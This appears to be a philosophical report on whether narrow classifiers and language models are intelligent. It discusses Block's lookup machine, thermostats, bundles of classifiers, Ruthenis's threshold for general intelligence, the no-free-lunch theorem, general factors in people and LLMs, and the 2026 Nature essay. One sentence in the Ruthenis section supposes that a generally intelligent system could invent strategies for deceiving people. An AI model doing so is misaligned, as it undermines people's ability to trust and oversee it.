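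A system that had seen the puzzle could recall those six actions, but they would not solve it with jugs of seven and eleven litres. A short program can solve every version. It tries each possible action, keeps a list of the states it has reached, tries each action again from those, and stops when a jug holds the right amount. The program relies on a memory and a loop, and the only thing it has to recognise is whether two numbers are equal.

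Downes's essay *Some Notes on Intelligence* replies to the writer Benjamin Riley, who had described inference, planning and abstraction as higher-order skills that are hard for LLMs. Downes answers that an LLM doesn't need to learn a higher principle, because seeing more solved examples makes its recognition more finely tuned, so it solves more problems.

Pattern recognition explains well how a skilled planner chooses which step to try. The jug program can try everything because a three-litre and a five-litre jug allow only 24 combinations of whole litres. A chess player with 30 possible moves a turn faces about 600 trillion sequences after ten turns, and has to recognise which few are worth examining. But recognising a promising move doesn't include remembering the position it leads to, comparing it with an alternative and going back. An LLM can do these things by writing out its working,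 but an ordinary image classifier can't.

Recognition is therefore a large part of intelligence but probably not all of it. Defenders of the scope view could say instead that recognition is one part of intelligence, but they would then need to explain why having that part amounts to having a little intelligence, when having a steering wheel does not amount to having a small car.

### Block's machine

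The philosopher Ned Block attacked a different assumption in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), that anything that replies sensibly to whatever people say to it must be intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down all the sensible conversations that would fit into an hour and store them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

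The machine Block imagined would give replies as good as its programmers could make them, but it only looks up text. Block concluded that the intelligence it displays is the programmers' and that the machine has about as much as a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

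Nobody could build the machine. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations of 30 turns, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but replied that a definition of intelligence should hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones.

The size of the table still matters when judging real systems. A machine that fits in a building and converses well for an hour can't be consulting a complete table, so it must be working out its answers from something much shorter. Liao and Gu reason similarly that a program that stored a puzzle's grids, with an arbitrary answer filled in, would be too long, so they would expect its answer to be wrong. Good behaviour across enough unforeseen cases is strong evidence against a lookup table, even if Block is right that intelligence doesn't consist in behaviour.

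### Whether a linear classifier is better than a table

A linear classifier seems to escape Block's objection when it replaces a table of answers with a shorter rule, but the holiday rule from the start of this report is longer than its table. The rule takes five yes-or-no facts, so there are 32 possible holidays, and a table of its answers needs 32 bits. The rule's six numbers take up 96 bits at two bytes each.

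Any advantage the rule has must come from how it was learnt. The 19 training examples cover at most 19 of the 32 holidays, so the learner supplied at least 13 answers that nobody had given it. But an engineer could now replace the rule with a table of the same 32 answers. Anyone who thinks the rule is intelligent and the table isn't will struggle to find a holiday for which the two give different answers.

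For larger classifiers, no one could write out a table of every answer. A linear classifier for handwritten digits has 7,850 adjustable numbers and takes up 15.7 kilobytes, but a table of its answers to every possible grey image of 28 by 28 pixels would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows. The classifier's makers considered at most a minute fraction of the images it can handle.

The classifier may also compress its training data slightly. The 60,000 correct labels take up about 24.9 kilobytes. If the classifier gets a typical 92% of them right, someone who already has the pictures could store it with corrections for its mistakes in about 20.6 kilobytes, a sixth less than the labels alone. The earlier digit network with a hidden layer handles new digits well, but it takes up 814 kilobytes, 33 times as much as the labels it is supposed to compress.

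Delétang and colleagues mention a fairer way to count the bits. The sender stores the training program instead of the finished network, and has the program predict each label before learning from it. Only the errors in those predictions add bits. Large networks do much better by this count, because it measures how quickly a learner comes to succeed on cases it hasn't yet seen. This is generalisation, and it is a property of the learner and the model together.

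People also use "compression" to mean throwing information away. A classifier with 1,000 labels reduces a photograph to about ten bits, too few to recover the picture. According to Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an LLM's ability to go beyond its training data ultimately results from this lossy compression. But a rule that recorded only whether ten particular pixels were dark would also reduce a photograph to ten bits, but would be useless. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that LLMs' test performance depended both on which information they kept and on how close their compression came to the theoretical optimum.

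### Thermostats and calculators

A thermostat set to 20 degrees can use the rule

score = 20 − room temperature

and turn the heating on when the score is above zero. This is a linear classifier with one input. If the holiday rule has some intelligence because it sorts its inputs with a weighted sum, then so does the thermostat, and critics think that a theory with this result has gone wrong somewhere.

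In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He thought this was legitimate, even though it doesn't help anyone understand thermostats, whose workings are easy to describe without mentioning beliefs. He also thought that simple cases make it clearer what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs to complicated machines.

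The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more qualified answer in *True Believers* (1981). He argued that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We could treat a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is, but this would tell us nothing new. A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate. Its "belief" isn't clearly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to a float. As a device gains more senses and ways of acting, fewer situations fit what is going on inside it. Dennett thought there was no point at which the device suddenly acquires real beliefs, but that the difference in degree between simple and complex devices was enormous.

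Someone who wants to keep thermostats out altogether needs a rule. The table compares three candidates.

| | Does it learn? | Does it handle cases beyond its training examples? | Does it keep acting to bring something about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, it had no examples | Yes |
| Calculator | No | No, it had no examples | No |
| Block's machine | No | No | No |
| PCA, run on new tables | Yes | A little | No |
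| Trained image classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring goals suits the scope view worst, because a thermostat would then count as intelligent and an image classifier would not. Those who favour this requirement usually mean pursuing a goal flexibly, such as by closing the window when the heating fails. If learning is required, the program that trained the classifier counts as intelligent, but the trained classifier does not. Only requiring generalisation includes the classifier and excludes the thermostat, the calculator and Block's machine, so defenders of the scope view should prefer it.

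Suppose an engineer trains a network to add, using a few thousand sums, and it then answers new sums correctly. A calculator gives the same answers, but the rule counts only the network as intelligent, purely because of how each was made. If someone typed the network's weights into a second machine by hand, it would be unclear whether the rule counted that machine as intelligent. A defender of the rule has to say either that a system's history matters, which concedes a good deal to Chollet, or that a calculator has some intelligence about arithmetic.

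It isn't absurd to call a calculator intelligent within a very narrow scope. Ice has a temperature, and this doesn't make the idea of temperature trivial. But people who ask whether an image classifier is intelligent usually want to know how it differs from a calculator, and for that they would need a description of the classifier's scope and how it learnt.

### Words that need a threshold

Even if a classifier belongs on a continuum with brains, it may not count as intelligent. Some words apply to any amount above zero, so even a feather has mass. Others, such as "tall", apply only above a threshold. A man of 150 centimetres is taller than a man of 140, but neither is tall.

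Comparisons give a rough test of whether any amount of a quality is enough for a word to apply. "This rod is more bent than that one, but neither is bent" contradicts itself, so any amount of bend is enough to make a rod bent. "This dog is more intelligent than that one, but neither is intelligent" makes sense. In ordinary English, then, having some intelligence isn't enough to count as intelligent, just as having some height isn't enough to count as tall. The scope view requires any amount to be enough, as it is for "bent".

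On the scope view, narrow skill is intelligence of a smaller scope. The noun "intelligence" may suit this view better than the adjective "intelligent", since a classifier could have some intelligence without being intelligent, just as a short man has some height without being tall. Read this way, the view claims fairly little, because it leaves open how much intelligence the classifier has.

Another reply is that the threshold might concern how well a system performs, not how many things it can do. Someone who speaks only French can be fluent, because "fluent" requires a high standard within one language, but nobody can be versatile at only one thing. If "intelligent" is like "fluent", an excellent classifier can pass the threshold for photographs, but if it is partly like "versatile", as Yudkowsky's definition implies, no improvement at labelling will get the classifier past the threshold.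 English speakers seem to use "intelligent" both ways. They call a good chess move intelligent without asking what else the player can do, but they would hesitate to call a person intelligent if she could do nothing but play chess.

The vague boundary of intelligence doesn't settle the matter for either side. One could build a series of systems from a thermostat to a human brain, each only slightly different from the next. If the brain is intelligent and no tiny change can remove intelligence, then the thermostat must be intelligent too. But the same reasoning, starting from a thermostat that isn't intelligent, leads to the conclusion that the brain isn't either, so it can't establish where the word applies. Someone who can't say where intelligence starts may still be quite sure that a thermostat lacks it, just as one can be sure that a single grain of sand isn't a heap.

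### The AI effect

Kurzweil and others have complained that people stop calling a task AI once a machine has mastered it. Chess is the usual example, and reading printed text is another. An Aalto University computing course quotes a similar remark by McCarthy and calls the pattern the AI effect.

Supporters of the scope view can treat it as a prejudice to deny that a program is intelligent because people understand how it works. Deep Blue played exactly as well after people understood it as before, so if its play looked intelligent at first, an explanation of the program shouldn't have changed that. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, suggests that "intelligence" may simply refer to whichever mental processes we can't yet explain. On that account, no machine that people understood could be intelligent, and neither could a brain that neuroscientists had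 fully explained.

Opponents can describe the same history as people learning from evidence. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, points out that human players use many abilities in chess, so people assumed that a machine would need all of them. Deep Blue showed that it needed very few. On this view, people who then stopped calling chess computers intelligent were correcting their mistaken assumption that a machine that played chess well would also have the rest of these abilities. They had no reason to stop calling Kasparov intelligent, because he still had those abilities.

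Usage has also moved in the opposite direction. Adams recalls that researchers in the 1990s avoided the label "AI" even for work that plainly deserved it, whereas by 2025 people were trying to claim it for almost everything that involved a computer. Because use of the label follows fashion so closely, it is poor evidence of what the machines can do.

Students in the Aalto course consider whether a system that plays noughts and crosses by following written instructions would exhibit artificial intelligence if they didn't know the instructions. Many people would change their answer after reading the instructions, but whether they should depends on what they learn. We have good reason to expect a system to fail at other tasks if we learn that it looks up its replies, as Block's machine does, or searches through chess moves, as Deep Blue did, but not if we learn only that it consists of weighted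 sums or neurons.

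## Whether general intelligence differs in scope or in kind

Suppose an engineer collects a thousand narrow classifiers, each with 100 labels. One names dog breeds, another finds fractures in X-rays of people, and another sorts e-mail. She joins them with a switch, another classifier that guesses which of the thousand should handle an input. If the switch is right 98% of the time and the classifiers are right 95% of the time, the combined system chooses from 100,000 labels and labels about 93% of its inputs correctly.

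The scope view's third premise is that narrow and general systems differ mainly in scope. If so, the bundle should be much closer to general intelligence than any of its parts, because its scope is far wider. But the engineer added only another narrow classifier.

### What the bundle lacks

The bundle can't use any two of its thousand skills together. If someone gives it an X-ray of a greyhound's leg, the switch has to send the image either to the dog-breed classifier or to the human-bone classifier. If someone asks it to sort mushrooms, which none of its parts has learnt to do, it will still pass the photograph to one of them and return an irrelevant label. Training one part doesn't improve the others either. If engineers retrained the dog-breed classifier to cope with blurred photographs, the cat classifier would be as bad at them as before.

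Each of these gaps has a fairly ordinary remedy. The parts could pass their results to one another. The bundle could include the learning program that trained its parts, so that it could train a new part when someone supplied labelled mushrooms. To allow transfer, the parts could share their early layers. The small digit network described earlier has 407,050 adjustable numbers, including 5,130 in its last layer. A thousand separate networks of that size would have 407 million in total. If they shared one set of features and kept their own last layers, they would have 5.5 million, and a new task would need only 5,130 more, provided the features suited it.

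At first, the repaired bundle would do little more than the original, but it could take on many more tasks later. So premise 3 depends on what we count as scope. If we count only the skills a system already has, the original bundle is nearly as general as the repaired one, which seems wrong. If we also count the tasks a system can learn or work out as they arise, the premise is more plausible, but a trained classifier's scope includes nothing beyond its labels.

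General intelligence might itself be a well-organised bundle of narrow methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts this kind of "ensemble", which would select, combine or create narrow methods as needed, with a "compact" general intelligence, which would use one method that works efficiently on any problem likely to come up in the real world. If general intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one domain should help in many others, whereas an ensemble mostly has to learn each domain separately.

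The essay finds signs of an ensemble in human vision. Damage to one region of the brain can leave adults unable to tell faces apart while they can still recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But people who were born blind use the visual part of the brain for other purposes, such as reading braille. A brain may therefore contain many specialised parts and still be able to use them for new tasks, which the engineer's bundle can't do.

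### Ruthenis's threshold

Adding keys to a pocket calculator lets it do more, but even with ten thousand keys it could do only what those keys do. A computer needs only a few basic operations. If it can store results, use them to choose its next step, and repeat, it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing-complete. A machine either has this property or lacks it, and adding keys alone doesn't provide it.

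In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the control of advanced AI, argues that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't, with nothing in between.

1. People can form a mental model of anything that mathematics can describe, at least with the help of pen and paper.
2. They can also treat a complicated system as a single new thing. A series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. The new thing follows rules of its own, which people can learn in turn.
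3. An agent always lives in a world too large to fit in its mind, so it needs such summaries, and it can't know in advance what the next one will be like.
4. General intelligence is therefore the ability to build a model of any new kind of thing and then use that model for planning. Being able to model anything is all or nothing, as it is for computers, so general intelligence is too.

He also compares general intelligence to probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the theory's rules, so anything that reasons well under uncertainty has to follow them. General intelligence might likewise have only one basic form.

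In discussing his post, Ruthenis said that other animals have to taste a new fruit to find out whether it is good, whereas a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out how to play well before making a move. One reader thought this underestimated animals.

If Ruthenis is right, premise 3 is false, because widening a classifier's scope never turns it into a general intelligence. He also denies that general intelligence can have a small scope. A system that could invent new fields of mathematics would have to understand new kinds of objects and plan with them, and he thinks the same machinery would let it invent strategies for deceiving people. On his account, a system that is brilliant at mathematics alone either has the general ability or is only recombining what it already knows.

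### Whether there is a threshold

Readers replied that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve, since even a computer with only one kind of instruction can have it. Ordinary computers passed this threshold decades ago, and programmers have combined them with planning programs in many ways without producing general intelligence. Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that the system must also be able to plan with whatever models it builds. That answer weakens his analogy, because an ability can vary by degree even if it has a yes-or-no precondition. For example, a person has to be alive to play the piano, but pianists vary a good deal in skill.

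Another difficulty is that a machine is strictly Turing-complete only if its memory is unlimited, and no brain or computer has unlimited memory. One reader pointed out that conscious thought can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program. Given real limits on memory and time, minds vary widely in how well they can model new things.

A third reply accepts the threshold but denies that anything dramatic happens there. Another reader compared general intelligence to the sum of a series:

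total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

We could read r as the average number of useful new ideas each idea leads to. If r is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the total is 1 ÷ (1 − r). If r is 1 or above, the chain can go on forever. This resembles Ruthenis's account, in which a generally intelligent system keeps building on concepts it has made for itself. The table shows the total for a chain with no end and for one that stops after 20 terms.

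| r | Total with no end | Total after 20 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 18.2 |
| 1 | No limit | 20.0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 57.3 |

Over unlimited time, systems on either side of r = 1 differ in kind. But a system at 0.99 does nearly as well as one at 1 over 20 terms, and someone watching r rise slowly would see no jump. A threshold can therefore be real even if systems reach it gradually and cross it unnoticed.

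Ruthenis partly agrees. He allows that a general core might first appear with very few resources, inside a system that still relied mostly on its old habits, and that it would then be hard to detect with tests. In 2023 he doubted that language models had such a core. His example was a prompt that assigns a value to a variable called "vulpnftj". That name almost certainly never appeared in a model's training data, but the model can still do the sum. He took this to mean that the model has a ready-made slot for variable names. He suspected that models do everything this way, with slots for things like an author's style or a kind of equation, and never form a new kind of slot.

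Ruthenis considered a test in which researchers train a model on everything people knew up to a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. He thought the results would be hard to interpret. A model might make a small discovery by joining two known ideas from distant subjects, which few people are in a position to do. A large discovery would be better evidence, but most people couldn't make one either, and he counts nearly everyone as generally intelligent. A reader suggested removing a whole scientific field from the training data, giving the model the problems that led people to invent the field, and seeing whether the model invents it too. Ruthenis agreed that such tests would be useful to develop. But until a test can distinguish a weak general intelligence from an advanced system of slots, the supposed difference in kind predicts little about what either can do.

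A difference in kind could consist of many separate properties rather than a single threshold. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists 23 properties that a general intelligence would need, such as having words that connect to things in the world, and argues that progress on one kind of property doesn't bring progress on the others. He draws the properties from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. As he acknowledges, humans are his only example of general intelligence, so it is hard to tell which properties are necessary and which are peculiar to humans. He also expects some of the 23 to reduce to others.

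### Whether people are general

The opposite objection is that nothing is generally intelligent, including us. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people are specialised and only seem general to themselves. He said that people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

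LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since writing a program that plays far better is no longer difficult. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for a computer. They conclude that human intelligence seems general to people because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

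Carlsen's losses to computers are better evidence of how well he plays chess than of the scope of what he can learn. He learnt chess, and he could presumably have learnt medicine or plumbing instead. As in the earlier comparison with Deep Blue, whether chess falls within human scope depends on the level of success required. Tasks that people can hardly do at all are better evidence that human scope is limited. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals use to find their way by sound.

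### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the theorem Chollet cites, that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready published it for search methods in 1997. A similar result holds for learners, and the holiday rule from the start of this report is small enough to show why.

If the 19 training examples are all different, the learner hasn't seen 13 of the 32 possible holidays. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to fill in the missing answers. For any one unseen holiday, the answer is "likes it" in exactly half of those ways and "doesn't" in the other half, so any prediction is right in half of them. Averaged over all 8,192, every learner gets 6.5 of the 13 right, whether it fits a linear classifier, tosses a coin or picks the least likely answer.

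The result assumes that learners are scored only on unseen cases and that every way of filling in those cases gets equal weight. Real people's tastes are more regular than the second assumption allows. Someone who has enjoyed every trip with museums will probably enjoy the next one, so a learner that expects regular tastes will predict better than a coin flip.

The theorem shows that a learner can succeed only if its assumptions suit its problems. It leaves open whether a learner could be good at every problem likely to arise in the actual world, since such problems are a tiny and very regular part of all possible ones. It also doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight.

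Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against complete generality because a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks without giving each one almost nothing. They infer that specialists will outcompete generalists, as they often do in nature and in markets. This is convincing when tasks compete for the same resources, but if tasks share features, as in the repaired bundle, adding one may take few extra resources, and practice at one may even help with another.

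### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he said that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it remarkable that people invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

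Goldfeder and colleagues answered that they hadn't confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well in every computable environment, while Hassabis's general intelligence means being able to adapt to any computable task, given enough resources. They say people can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, which they don't consider obvious, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

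A standard of general intelligence that counts every possible rule for sorting cases makes all possible minds look equally incapable. Sixty yes-or-no facts give 2⁶⁰ possible cases. A typical rule for sorting them into two groups has no pattern, so the only way to know it is to store the answer for every case, which takes about 144 million gigabytes. A computer could in principle follow such a rule, but nobody could learn it or would want to.

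Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault, because "given enough time and memory" makes up for almost any weakness. An old laptop could also run anything computable on those terms. Unlike the laptop, people find solutions for themselves, often quickly, and neither side's definition measures that ability. Goldfeder and colleagues come closer to measuring this with their proposed replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would judge by how fast a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn.

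If Goldfeder and colleagues are right about people, every intelligence has a limited scope, so a classifier's limits alone don't show that it lacks intelligence. This removes one objection to the scope view, but it doesn't show that any scope, however small, is enough for intelligence, just as a single book isn't a library even though every library's collection is limited. Their proposal also favours learners over trained models, so most of the credit would go to the program that trained the classifier.

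### The general factor in people

People who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others, which one might not expect if general intelligence were only a collection of separate skills. Ilić and Gignac give the average correlation between mental tests as 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor, or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

This factor is closely related to the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with one another by the same amount, r, the first component's share of the variation is

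(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

For the maths and physics marks in the earlier example, k is 2 and r is 0.5, which gives the same 75% as before. For 12 tests with a correlation of 0.475, the share is 52%. So a large general factor mostly restates the fact that the tests correlate. It doesn't show that one underlying ability causes the correlation.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates these two claims, which people often confuse, and mentions several rival explanations of the general factor. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, much as real tests do, although nobody in this example has a general ability. Other explanations are that skills help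 one another develop during childhood, or that many tests draw on the same few processes. A general factor is therefore compatible with general intelligence being either one thing or a bundle.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, argues that the concept of intelligence is useful either way. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he compares intelligence with strength. Mike Tyson is better than Alexander's grandmother at lifting, boxing and gripping, and we call all of these strength because they usually go together. But there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Alexander compares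 this with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's left and right hands.

The correlations also allow for many exceptions. Alexander reports that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high for someone selected only for chess but lower than one might expect of the world's best player. Savants, who have low ability in most areas and very high skill in one, are an extreme case. Alexander takes them as evidence only that the correlation is 0.72 and not 1.

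Savants resemble narrow classifiers only slightly. A savant who can name the weekday of any date in history but can't do most schoolwork may still recognise his family, follow a conversation and find his way home. His case shows that one skill can far exceed a person's others, but not that a skill could exist in a mind that had no others.

### Correlated scores in language models

Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an even stronger pattern than in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of 0.54.

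There are several reasons for caution. The tests were all in text and covered mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense, but not spatial ability. Some were nearly the same test, since scores on the health test and the law and ethics test correlated at 0.98. But two sets of elementary maths questions correlated at only 0.35, so similar content doesn't fully explain the pattern. Long tests also give steadier scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac also removed near-duplicate models partly by comparing their names, so closely related models with different names may have remained.

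Krakauer looked at how the pattern changed over time, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, and only 19 models had results for all five of his core tests. For those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. Later models are better at almost everything, which makes any two tests correlate, so he also removed the trend with release date. The share fell to 77%, so release date explains only part of the correlation.

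He then analysed each period separately, using four tests.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, with some going deeper into reasoning and others relying on broad recall. This may be right, but as he acknowledges, four models are too few to establish it. Even four unrelated tests would give a share of at least 25%.

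His other evidence also needs care, because subtracting a general component can itself produce negative correlations. When he subtracted it from the five core tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But the tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. With five tests that vary about equally, that alone forces the average correlation to be near −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with writing code (0.53).

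### The football quotient

All of these models learnt to predict text by similar methods, which may be why their abilities rise together. A reply to Alexander makes this point with an imaginary "football quotient" that combines skills such as dribbling and shooting. Among people, it would be a fair guide to who plays well. But if the test had a written part and a physical part, GPT-4 would do very well on the written part and be unable to take the physical one, while a trained monkey would fail the written part but might manage some of the physical one.

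The reply concludes that human abilities go together largely because people have much the same equipment, including sight, memory, language and control of their limbs. AI systems needn't share any of these. It therefore makes sense to ask whether GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2, but not whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

Whether a general factor appears depends on the population tested. If three specialists each score 1 on their own test and 0 on the other two, any two of the tests correlate at −0.5, because being good at one guarantees being bad at the other. This population has no general factor. If we replace the specialists with bundles of specialists, some built by good engineers and some by poor ones, the good bundles will do better on every test. A general factor will then appear, although no bundle can transfer skill from one task to another.

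Alexander's defenders can still argue that different AI abilities have a common cause. One reader suggested that the amount of computation might play the role in AI systems that *g* plays in people, and Alexander stresses that larger networks with more training data have improved at many tasks at once. This explanation fits language models well but image classifiers less well, because a bigger network trained only to label photographs may label them better but won't learn to write. The classifier example supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning not to infer broad ability from a machine's high score on one test.

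### Whether language models are already general

Large language models have made this dispute less hypothetical. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 computer. Earlier machines did one kind of calculation, but engineers could program ENIAC with loops and conditions. It was slow and awkward but already general, and the paper claims the same of language models. Ruthenis uses the same analogy but reaches the opposite conclusion. Both sides accept that generality in computers has a threshold, but the analogy doesn't show whether language models have crossed it.

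In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They use a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Erika Johnson, who described the essay for their university, they look for breadth across domains and depth within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

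They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is holding an adequate conversation. Other researchers at their university had found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The second tier is expert work, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving PhD-level problems, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

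Their position is close to premise 3. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They are still sure that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, but this leaves open whether it has narrow intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, commenting there, used the lookup table much as Ned Block had, to argue that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and he thinks it is reasonable, not prejudiced, to take this into account. Will Conner, another philosopher who commented, proposed that a general intelligence must transfer its knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require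 autonomy, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it acted only when asked. Conner thought this reply needed more argument.

Transfer is the part of his proposal that matters most for the bundle of classifiers, and language models do better at it than the bundle. One network, rather than separate programs joined by a switch, learnt translation, arithmetic and law by predicting text. It can also combine them, for example by explaining a French contract in English and checking its sums. Anyone who thinks general intelligence needs a special ingredient must now either say what these systems lack or accept that training on a wide enough task can supply it. But language models also pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt and use their own writing as a working memory. An ordinary image classifier does neither, so the two differ in more than scope.

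The definition in the *Nature* essay also drew criticism. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay measures generality by human tasks, yet calls it a human-centred bias when critics object that models lack bodies. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still fail the definition, because people can control their movements and the alien could not. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" and suggests that the question itself may be the bigger problem. Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have assumed that people have general intelligence. Turing defined universality for computation, and a universal machine usually runs a program much more slowly than a machine built for it. Easwaran suggested that if intelligence includes acting in time, the universal machine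 could be much less intelligent than the specialised machine it imitates.

Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that children learn from few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition, the one who took a year is more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge.
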